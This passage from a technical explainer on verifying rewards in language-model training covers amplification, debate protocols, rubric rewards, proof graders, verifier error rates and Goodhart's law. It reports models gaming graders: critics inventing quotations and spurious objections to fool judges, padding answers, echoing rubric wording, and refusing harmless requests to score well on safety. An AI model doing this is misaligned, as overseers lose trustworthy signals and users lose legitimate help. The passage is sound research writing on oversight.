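| Add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks | Fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |
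| Find the distance between two points in a network | Finds the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Find the label of the group that contains a point | Moves to a point nearer the label and asks again | 20,000 |

Christiano and colleagues compared this training with ordinary training on the true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples, whereas amplification needed only the calls to H in the table. Demonstrating how to split a question can therefore take much less effort than supplying solutions. But H was a short program in these experiments, not a person, and Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real questions.

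Wrong sub-answers are one weak point, because if H can't check them, errors compound as they do over the steps of a solution. With independent errors, 99% accuracy at the bottom would fall to 0.99^32, or 72%, after five doublings. In the permutation task, the measured loss from one level to the next was slight. In the network task, H had some protection because it could test whether X's proposed first step led to a neighbouring point, compare it with a random alternative and keep the better one. A person who can't recognise a wrong reply lacks this protection, so X is trained on the mistaken conclusion.

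Some questions may also be impossible to split into parts. Christiano and colleagues reply that the split doesn't have to be efficient, since any improvement over X's unaided answer gives X something to learn. They imagine H comparing two designs for a city's transit system by asking about cost, usefulness and risks, and splitting each of those further. H would still have to weigh the replies against each other, which takes value judgements. Checking each part separately can also miss some faults, as when an argument uses a word in one sense at the start and another at the end. Results from the five tasks can't settle this dispute, because each task came with an exact rule for splitting it.

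### Debate and the argument that nobody can refute

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others also proposed in 2018, requires less of the person. Two models argue for opposite answers, a judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The correct answer is the one whose defender wins when both sides argue as well as they can.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one model that writes a large change to a program and a second model, the critic, that looks for faults in it. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the calculation, the critic disputes one step, and the argument narrows until it depends on which version of a library the live system uses. The judge can check that fact without understanding the rest of the change.

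The main objection is that a flawed argument can be too long and too hard for either side to expose. Suppose a dishonest debater divides a false claim into 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can work out which. The critic may be certain that the argument fails, but has to name the false sub-claim and has only a 1% chance of guessing it. Such "obfuscated" arguments arose in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020, although nobody had set out to create them.

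An earlier answer to the objection required the debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. That works in theory, but it gives up debate's main attraction, that the judge looks at only a small part of the argument. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one. Alice must then argue that one of these estimates is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If she can't find a bad estimate, Bob wins.

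In the example, Bob can give every sub-claim a probability of 0.99. Alice can't fault any of these estimates, because she can't settle the sub-claims either. If the 100 sub-claims are independent, Bob's estimates give her whole argument only a 37% chance of being right (0.99^100), so it no longer supports her claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always use computing effort comparable to Alice's to find estimates that she can't distinguish from the truth.

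This protection can also make honest provers lose. A sound argument with 100 essential steps would look just as doubtful under Bob's estimates. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims have little effect on the conclusion. A program with many overlapping tests can meet this condition, but a long chain of reasoning in which every link matters may not. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are sound. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability with the wrong kind of probability.

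### Experiments with debate

A designer can't learn from theorems about ideal play whether a critic helps a real judge. In earlier experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the case where the judge sees everything but is weaker than the debaters. A strong model wrote an answer, the same model acting as a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In the baseline, there was no critic and the strong model only defended its own answer. The score is the average of the F1 score for recognising right answers and the F1 score for recognising wrong ones.

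| Writer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and once a critic had spoken, the judge checked less and tended to summarise the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a designer can measure both conditions beforehand on problems with known answers. Almost all of the benefit came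 from the critic's first statement, so further rounds of rebuttal took more computation without improving accuracy.

Training is a harder test because both debaters learn what persuades the judge. Kenton and colleagues repeated their experiment with a critic. The same model learned both roles, and the judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, for example, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, and the judge remained about as reliable as before.

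The result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome of training with debate, and they had to limit critiques to 150 words to prevent it. The limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limit, critics told to confirm correct solutions rarely did so by the end, because training rewarded only rejections. When the team weakened the judge, critics made up quotations from the solutions. A rebuttal from the writer helped in that case, though it had not helped in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, which involved no training. Kenton and colleagues also describe parallel work by Wells and others in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

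People may respond to debate differently from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 participants on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single advocate, who defended the right statement in some sessions and the wrong one in others, produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Pooling several people's choices by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

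The study deliberately balanced participants who began with right and wrong beliefs, and random guessing would score 50%, so an accuracy of 57.6% would make a very noisy reward. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A designer who replaces human judges with a cheaper model can't assume that debate will help that model in the same way.

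### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric puts in writing the standard that a debate leaves to the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of weighted criteria for a given request, and the reward as the weighted sum of an answer's scores on them. Some developers use the same principles for every request, while others write a new rubric for each.

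A common kind of rubric gives points for required content, subtracts points for errors, and divides the total by the maximum possible score. Suppose a rubric for a doctor's referral letter gives 6 points for the diagnosis, 4 for a list of medicines and −5 for a wrong dose. A letter that includes the diagnosis and the list but gets a dose wrong scores (6 + 4 − 5)/10 = 0.5. If the rubric's author forgot about doses, the same letter scores 1.

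The judge, usually another language model, only decides whether each item is present, which is easier than grading the whole letter. But any item's wording leaves room for interpretation. A letter that says bleeding risk should be considered satisfies "Mentions the bleeding risk". Shan and Shao describe models exploiting this by padding answers to look complete, refusing harmless requests to score well on safety, or repeating the rubric's own words, as in "I have ensured safety". Broad qualities are the hardest to define. Even when a rubric describes each level of helpfulness, its scores agree only moderately with human consensus, with a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.4.

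### Attacking the rubric before training

When a model writes its own training tasks, it also has to write the grading rubrics, which nobody has checked. In October 2026, Dai, Liu and colleagues reported in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* that an adversary could exploit nearly 99% of such rubrics. Their method tests each rubric before using it in training.

A proposer model writes a medical task and a rubric from reference texts. An adversary that can read the rubric then tries to earn a high score with an answer that helps nobody. For comparison, the same model also answers the task honestly, this time with the rubric hidden. If the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher, the task goes straight into training. Otherwise, the method tries to repair the rubric by adding criteria. It keeps a new penalty only if it applies to the bad answer and not the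 honest one, and a new requirement only if the honest answer alone meets it. The proposer rewrites the task and rubric, and the adversary tries again to exploit the rubric. The rewrite replaces the original only if the bad answer's advantage has shrunk.

One task concerned an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who needed protection against strokes. The original rubric gave a high score to an answer that miscalculated the patient's stroke risk and recommended a reduced dose without justification. After the repair added criteria for both points, the average reward on this task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

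Every task enters training after at most two attempts, even if the adversary can still beat its rubric, as it can for most tasks. After the first repair during training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. The repairs still cut the bad answer's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01 on the tasks with adopted rewrites. The exploits also go back to a model that rewrites the proposer's instructions for later tasks.

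The models were tested on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. The method never used this benchmark for training. A nine-billion-parameter model scored 0.424 when trained on unrepaired tasks and 0.533 when trained with the full method. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.392 and 0.516. When a frozen copy of the smaller model filled every supporting role, including the judge, the gain was still 10.3 points. The larger model also improved on legal and financial tasks, although it had been trained on medical ones.

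The adversary accounts for only part of the improvement. Updating the proposer's instructions without it raised the smaller model's score to 0.506, and the attacks and repairs added another 2.7 points. Most of the smaller model's total gain came from writing tasks such as discharge summaries, where its score rose from 0.199 to 0.590. It gained half a point each on consultation and research.

Dai and colleagues also examined 12,147 cases from training in which the rubric gave its top score to an answer that lost a separate comparison made without the rubric. The most common fault, in 33% of cases, was a missing penalty. The answer met the criteria but also contained something wrong or unsafe that no criterion covered. For example, one business report treated the entire market as the firm's own revenue. Another 29% came from loosely worded criteria, which either accepted a passing mention or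 rejected the right content because the answer used a synonym. Missing requirements caused only about 1%. These counts suggest that rubric writers, who tend to list what an answer should include, should spend more effort on what it must not contain.

In 17% of the cases, the rubric was not at fault, because the supposedly better answer wasn't better. That share rose to 24% on the legal, financial and scientific tasks. These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the cases, but any method that uses an honest answer as the standard has this weakness. If the honest answer contains an error that the adversary's answer avoids, the repair can add a criterion that rewards the error.

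### A grader for proofs and a second grader to check it

DeepSeek tried to make the judge more capable by training a model to grade proofs written in prose, as described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The grader writes an analysis of a proof's faults and then gives the proof a score s′. If the experts' score was s, the grader's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

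This reward has the same weakness as an answer key. A grader can correctly give a bad proof 0 while complaining about faults that don't exist. DeepSeek therefore had experts rate the analyses as well and trained a second grader on those ratings. It reads the proof and the first grader's analysis, and judges whether the alleged faults are real and justify the score. The first grader's reward is then multiplied by this rating, so an invented fault costs it reward even when the score is right. The average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. (The ratings came from the second grader, whose approval the first had been trained to win.)

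The first grader provides the proof-writing model's reward, but the model must also grade its own proof. The proof accounts for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. If the proof is worthless, the model receives nothing for presenting it as perfect but can receive 0.24 for correctly explaining what is wrong with it.

As the writer improved, its proofs became harder to grade and the experts' labels covered fewer of the new mistakes. DeepSeek had the first grader assess each new proof many times and the second check the faults it reported, with a majority of checks needed to confirm them. A proof got a low score if enough assessments found confirmed faults, and full marks if none did. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced the experts' labels altogether. With a large amount of computation per problem, the final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam,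 a university competition, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

These scores are strong evidence that models can learn to write and check contest proofs without translating them into Lean. They are weaker evidence about judges less capable than the model, because the proof-writing model started from the grader's parameters. The experts who scored the proofs could also fully understand them, although human graders' standards can shift as they work.

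### What the verdict rests on

Each method gives the judge a smaller task than deciding whether the whole answer is right, and fails when the judge can't do the smaller task.

| Method | What the judge has to do | What the verdict rests on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Split the question and combine the replies | Replies that are right, or whose errors the person can notice | Five small tasks with a program in the person's place |
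| Debate | Settle a narrow dispute | A critic that finds the real flaw, and a judge that checks it | Mathematics, programming, puzzles and factual questions |
| Repaired rubrics | Decide whether each listed item is present | A list that covers the errors that matter, and an honest answer that deserves to win | Medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks |
| DeepSeek's graders | Find faults and confirm that they are real | Expert scores for earlier proofs that still apply to new ones | Contest proofs |

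The choice depends on what the available people can do. Doctors who couldn't write the best answer may still be able to list dangerous mistakes in advance, so a rubric suits them. Mathematicians who can recognise a good proof can supply scores for a grader. If nobody can anticipate the mistakes but someone could confirm one that a critic pointed out, debate is the better choice, provided the critic is better than the judge at finding mistakes. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Engels and others of four oversight games, in which debate did best at a fixed difference in ability between the overseer and the supervised model. Success rates fell in all four games as the supervised model grew stronger.

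Combining the methods would let a critic argue that an answer contains a serious error missing from the rubric, which would address the most common fault that Dai and colleagues found. However, the judge would then have to assess an error that no expert had described, and a critic trained to win could invent one.

These experiments all rely on tasks where somebody already knows the answer or can recognise a good one, because researchers otherwise couldn't find out whether the judge was right. More data of the same kind won't remove this limitation. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics for this reason, and they name moving to tasks without checkable answers as the most important open question. On those tasks, it may be much harder for a judge to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one, and researchers would have no answer key for detecting its mistakes.

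## Testing a criterion before training on it

Before training on a verifier's verdicts, a designer can estimate how often they are wrong by comparing them with trusted labels for a sample of answers. Labelling a few hundred answers by hand is often practical, even when labelling every answer in the loop is not.

### Measuring false acceptance and false rejection

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. To measure them, the designer can:

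1. Have the model that is about to be trained answer several hundred problems from outside the training set.
2. Obtain a trusted label for each answer, from experts or from a carefully checked key.
3. Run the verifier on the same answers without the labels, using exactly the settings planned for training.
4. Count the wrong answers it accepts and the right answers it rejects, and compute the two rates separately.
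5. Repeat the test on problems as hard as those the loop will eventually reach.

A verifier's settings can matter as much as the choice of verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms, and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

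When programs that compare answers by fixed rules make a mistake, they usually reject a right answer, whereas language models usually accept a wrong one. On 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. One exception, a trained reward model in the survey, accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

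Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. How many of the accepted answers are right depends on how often the model solves the problems:

| Share of all answers that are right | Right answers accepted, per 1,000 answers | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 answers | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 53% |
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 19% |

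The verifier has the same error rates in both rows, but on the harder problems most of the answers it accepts are wrong because there are many more wrong answers to accept. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. The verifier gives the correct verdict on 80.5% of the answers in the second row, while one that rejected every answer would be correct on 95% but leave nothing to train on.

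If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and the model makes 16 independent attempts at a problem it never solves, at least one wrong answer passes about 97% of the time (1 − 0.8^16). With true labels, such a problem would have no effect on GRPO training, but if the verifier accepts three of the 16, each of those wrong answers gets an advantage of +2.08. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because extra computation can't separate the wrong answers that pass from the right ones, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out.

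The 97% figure assumes that the verifier's errors on the 16 attempts are independent. If all 16 contain the same wrong answer in the same form, a rule-based checker accepts either all or none of them, and the chance of a false acceptance is only 20%. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly such errors cluster in 24,998 groups of eight answers by a small Qwen model. The correlation within a group was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers then carry as much information about the error rate as

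8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones. Some of this clustering may simply reflect differences in difficulty between problems, which Xin did not separate out.

A test should therefore use many problems with a few answers each. Even if it includes 100 independent wrong answers and the verifier accepts 20 of them, the true rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. In the second row of the table, the share of accepted answers that are right could then be anywhere from about 15% to 28%.

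### Harder problems and stronger models

Error rates measured on easy problems don't carry over to hard ones. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without a reference solution. Difficulty mainly affected how often the models rejected right answers. By Gupta and Joshi's account, this rate rose from 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems to 49% on the hardest. The models often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so they rejected right answers when their own solution was wrong.

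How often a verifier accepted wrong answers depended mainly on which model had written them. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible errors, whereas strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. If 20% of the answers are right and the verifier accepts 90% of those, filtering raises the share of right answers to 41% when the verifier accepts 32% of the wrong ones, but only to 21% when it accepts 83%.

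A loop is meant to make the model stronger, so a test on the starting model's answers will probably understate how often the criterion later accepts wrong answers. Including answers from a stronger model in the sample can give some warning. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring the error rates again whenever the model that writes the answers changes. Gupta and Joshi caution that the evidence for this increase in false acceptance comes mainly from judges that have no reference answer, so it is less certain for programs that compare answers with a key.

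### When the error rate is not enough

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens if a verifier's errors are random. They combine the two rates into one number,

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate,

which is 0.7 for the verifier in the example. Let p be the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly. In their simplified model of GRPO, p changes at the rate

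−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and errors only slow the process. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. A problem that the model never solves has p = 1, so the rate is zero and p stays where it is. In programming experiments with artificially flipped rewards, learning reversed when J changed sign, as predicted.

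The same reasoning makes the 19% figure less alarming. If the loop trains each new model to reproduce exactly the accepted answers, the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, each round. This holds only if every wrong answer has the same 20% chance of passing. If one wrong answer in five has some trait, such as a confident closing summary, and the verifier accepts all of these and rejects every other wrong answer, the measured false acceptance rate is still 20%.

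| Share of answers that are right | Random errors | Errors tied to one trait |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 5% |
| After round 1 | 19% | 19% |
| After round 2 | 52% | 18% |
| After round 3 | 83% | 16% |
| After round 4 | 96% | 15% |

The two verifiers look identical in the initial test and after one round. After that, every remaining wrong answer has the trait and always passes, while right answers pass only 90% of the time.

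Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using verifiers with planted faults. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. A verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" made progress stall, and one that accepted any answer containing "python" destroyed the model's ability to do the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% with the "Certainly" verifier and 0.6% with the "python" verifier, compared with 85.6% with a correct one.

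The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it in front of mostly correct working. Those rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code and invented its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trait's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of answers with that trait, computed from true labels. If a trait is common at the start and its conditional advantage is negative, rewarding it tends to cause collapse. A designer can calculate both quantities from a labelled sample before training.

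In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the true value. The team then halved this tolerance by accepting errors on only one side of the true value. This lowered the initial false acceptance rate, but the trained models were worse, probably because they had learned to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

False rejections did less damage, even when they were very common. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But a verifier that rejects every answer to some type of problem gives the model nothing to learn from on that type.

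### Why wrong majority votes can cancel out

Majority voting produces many wrong labels, yet in the experiments described earlier, training on majority votes often matched training on true labels for a while before it collapsed. Wilson, Huang and Huang argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) that a wrong vote on one problem does little harm unless wrong votes on other problems push the model in the same direction.

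Five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters each wrote 16 solutions per problem, and the researchers computed the gradient for each solution. An update is the sum of these gradients weighted by the advantages, so they could calculate the update from majority votes and the update from true labels on the same solutions.

The cosine of the angle between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Even two updates from true labels differ if they come from different problems, and here their cosines ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. To correct for this, Wilson and colleagues split the problems into two halves and calculated

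c = X / √(YZ).

X is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the true-label update on the other. Y is the cosine between the two halves' true-label updates, and Z is the cosine between their vote updates. For the smallest model, X, Y and Z were 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, so c was about 1.00. Across the five models, c ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, and none differed from 1 by more than the margin of error.

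A wrong label has little effect even on its own problem, because all the problems in a batch change the same parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first training batch of the four-billion-parameter model, the majority vote was wrong on 76 of the problems used in the comparison. The team estimated that the update from the votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

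### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the vote update into two parts:

G(vote) = (1 − β) G(true) + E.

Here β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the true-label update that is missing from the voted-label update. E is perpendicular to the true-label update, and its length relative to that update is the misdirection, R. The cosine between the true-label and voted-label updates is (1 − β)/√((1 − β)² + R²). Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so only misdirection changes the direction of the update.

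Whether misdirection matters depends on how the errors add up. If 100 errors of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is about 10 times as long as one of them. If they all point the same way, it is 100 times as long. The gradients from true labels do share a direction, so their sum eventually grows in proportion to the number of problems, while unrelated errors grow only with its square root. Large batches therefore make unrelated errors negligible, however common they are. If the errors share a direction, R instead approaches

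ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g),

and a larger batch can't reduce it further. In this formula, ε is the share of problems with a wrong majority, s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of the errors and the true gradients, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely each group is aligned. In the four-billion-parameter model, the voting errors were 30 to 60 times less aligned than the true gradients at the start of training, and about as unrelated as the gradients from a random reward.

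Random flips of the true labels are the simplest case of unrelated errors. If each label flips independently with probability e, a right answer gets a reward of 1 with probability 1 − e and a wrong answer with probability e. The average difference in reward shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e, and subtracting the group average removes everything else. The expected update is therefore 1 − 2e times the true one. With e = 0.3, it is 40% as long and points the same way. (This is also J when both error rates equal e.)

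To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the labels of the smallest model's answers in two ways. One flipped labels at random. The other flipped the same fraction by a rule based on length, marking the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The table gives c, the corrected cosine between each resulting update and the true-label update.

| Labels flipped | At random | By length |
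|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. At 30%, the length rule turned the update slightly away from the correct direction. On the same answers, a ready-made reward model scored 0.98 and a self-certainty reward scored 0.90, or 0.97 when corrected for length. The corrected self-certainty reward scored only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. A designer with true labels for a few hundred problems could run this comparison on any criterion before training.

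### Limits of the result

Each comparison covers only the next update from one checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Two full training runs can still give different results, and in practice they did. Wilson and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter model for 20 steps with each kind of label and tested it on 500 MATH problems. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes but to 84.5% with true labels.

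The researchers don't fully explain this gap. Doubling the batch did not close it in a check after 10 steps, but the errors from successive steps shared a small common component and accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Voting errors also partly persist within each problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes votes that go wrong by chance in a small sample from votes that are wrong because the model's most common answer is wrong, which more data may not fix.

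The training runs were also short and used only one model, from a family that can improve even with meaningless rewards. The collapses that Shafayat and colleagues saw on DAPO began only after hundreds of updates. The two sets of results are compatible, because giving the same answer to every problem is an extreme form of shared error. But Wilson and colleagues did not train long enough to see unrelated errors become shared.

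Their results also show a drawback of freezing the votes, one of the repairs for collapse. After 20 steps, votes from the starting model were almost as accurate as fresh ones (correct on 33% of problems, against 35%), but they produced only 63% of the update that true labels would have given, compared with 98% for fresh votes.

### Checks for shared errors

Without computing gradients, a designer can look for traits that make the verifier more likely to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Checking many traits on one sample will turn up some differences by chance, so any that appear need confirming on fresh answers. Useful checks include:

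- Length: sort the wrong answers by length and compare how often the verifier accepts the shortest and the longest.
- Style and format: reword an answer or change its notation without changing its meaning, and see whether the verdict changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a process reward model for which 43% of a trained model's gain in reward vanished after rephrasing.
- Confidence: rewrite wrong answers in a more certain tone, and check whether acceptance also rises with the model's own confidence.
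- Near misses: test answers slightly above and slightly below the true value, since a one-sided tolerance can do more harm than a wider one.
- Individual problems: look for problems that account for many of the errors. In Chuyifei Zhang's experiment with weak tests, according to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false acceptances.
- Widely held misconceptions: include questions whose popular answer is wrong. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail on these, though they did not test it. Adding more judges may not help, because judges can share the misconception. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models gave only about as much information as two independent judges.

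## Finding out whether the model is gaming the criterion

Training pushes the model towards the verifier's mistakes, so a criterion that passed every test before training can stop matching the target later. This problem is often summarised by the popular form of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

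### Four ways for a score to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The examples in the table concern a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to predict how good they will think an answer is.

| Variant | Why score and target separate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | An ordinary answer gets top marks because the score is noisy |
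| Extremal | The score tracks the target only in the usual range | Longer answers were better in the training data, but enormous ones are not |
| Causal | The score responds to something that accompanies quality without producing it | Informative answers tend to be longer, but padding adds no information |
| Adversarial | Whatever receives the score manipulates it | A model finds out how the scorer works and acts on that |

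The regressional variant is the mildest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, take a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance. With equal variances, half of any high score is luck. But expected quality still rises with the score, so harder selection brings smaller gains than the score promises and never a loss. That depends on very large errors being very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top-scoring answers.

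### A criterion that cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a higher score can never mean a worse result. Let π be a policy, meaning a way of behaving, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be its average total reward under the criterion and under the target. The criterion is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

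They illustrate this with a robot that has to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A criterion that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. One that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot simply cleans each room or leaves it. At worst, this criterion gives no credit for a clean kitchen.

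That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans just the kitchen, and another cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. The criterion gives them 0 and 0.5, while the target gives them 1 and 0.5, so the criterion ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever every random policy is allowed, a criterion is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the target does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Language models choose their words at random, so this result makes it hard to write a simplified criterion that is perfectly safe for them.

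The proof is short for policies that may choose randomly between two plans at the start. A safe criterion and the target must share a best plan and a worst one. For any policy π, some mixture of these two plans matches its score on the criterion, and some mixture matches its value on the target. If the two mixtures had different proportions, a mixture halfway between them would beat π on one measure and lose to it on the other, which cannot happen with a safe criterion. The proportions must therefore be equal, so the two measures rank all policies alike.

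Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the criterion doesn't help. But with a finite list of policies, a safe and non-trivial simplification of this kind may exist, as with the robot that never acts at random.

The theorem shows that gaming is possible, but not that training will lead to it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that training would never produce. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead considers a criterion that correlates with the target under some base policy, such as the starting model. It defines the criterion as hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the target than the base policy, a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A designer can look for signs that a criterion is hackable by checking whether the trained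 model does worse on the target than the model the loop started from.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a language model optimises a reward model's score. Asking people to judge quality at every point would have cost too much, so they defined true quality as the score from a fixed reward model with six billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers for a small reward model's score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

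Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting one, a measure of how far the model has moved. True quality, counted from the starting level, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β governs the decline. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, it peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero when d = 7.4. The small reward model's score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

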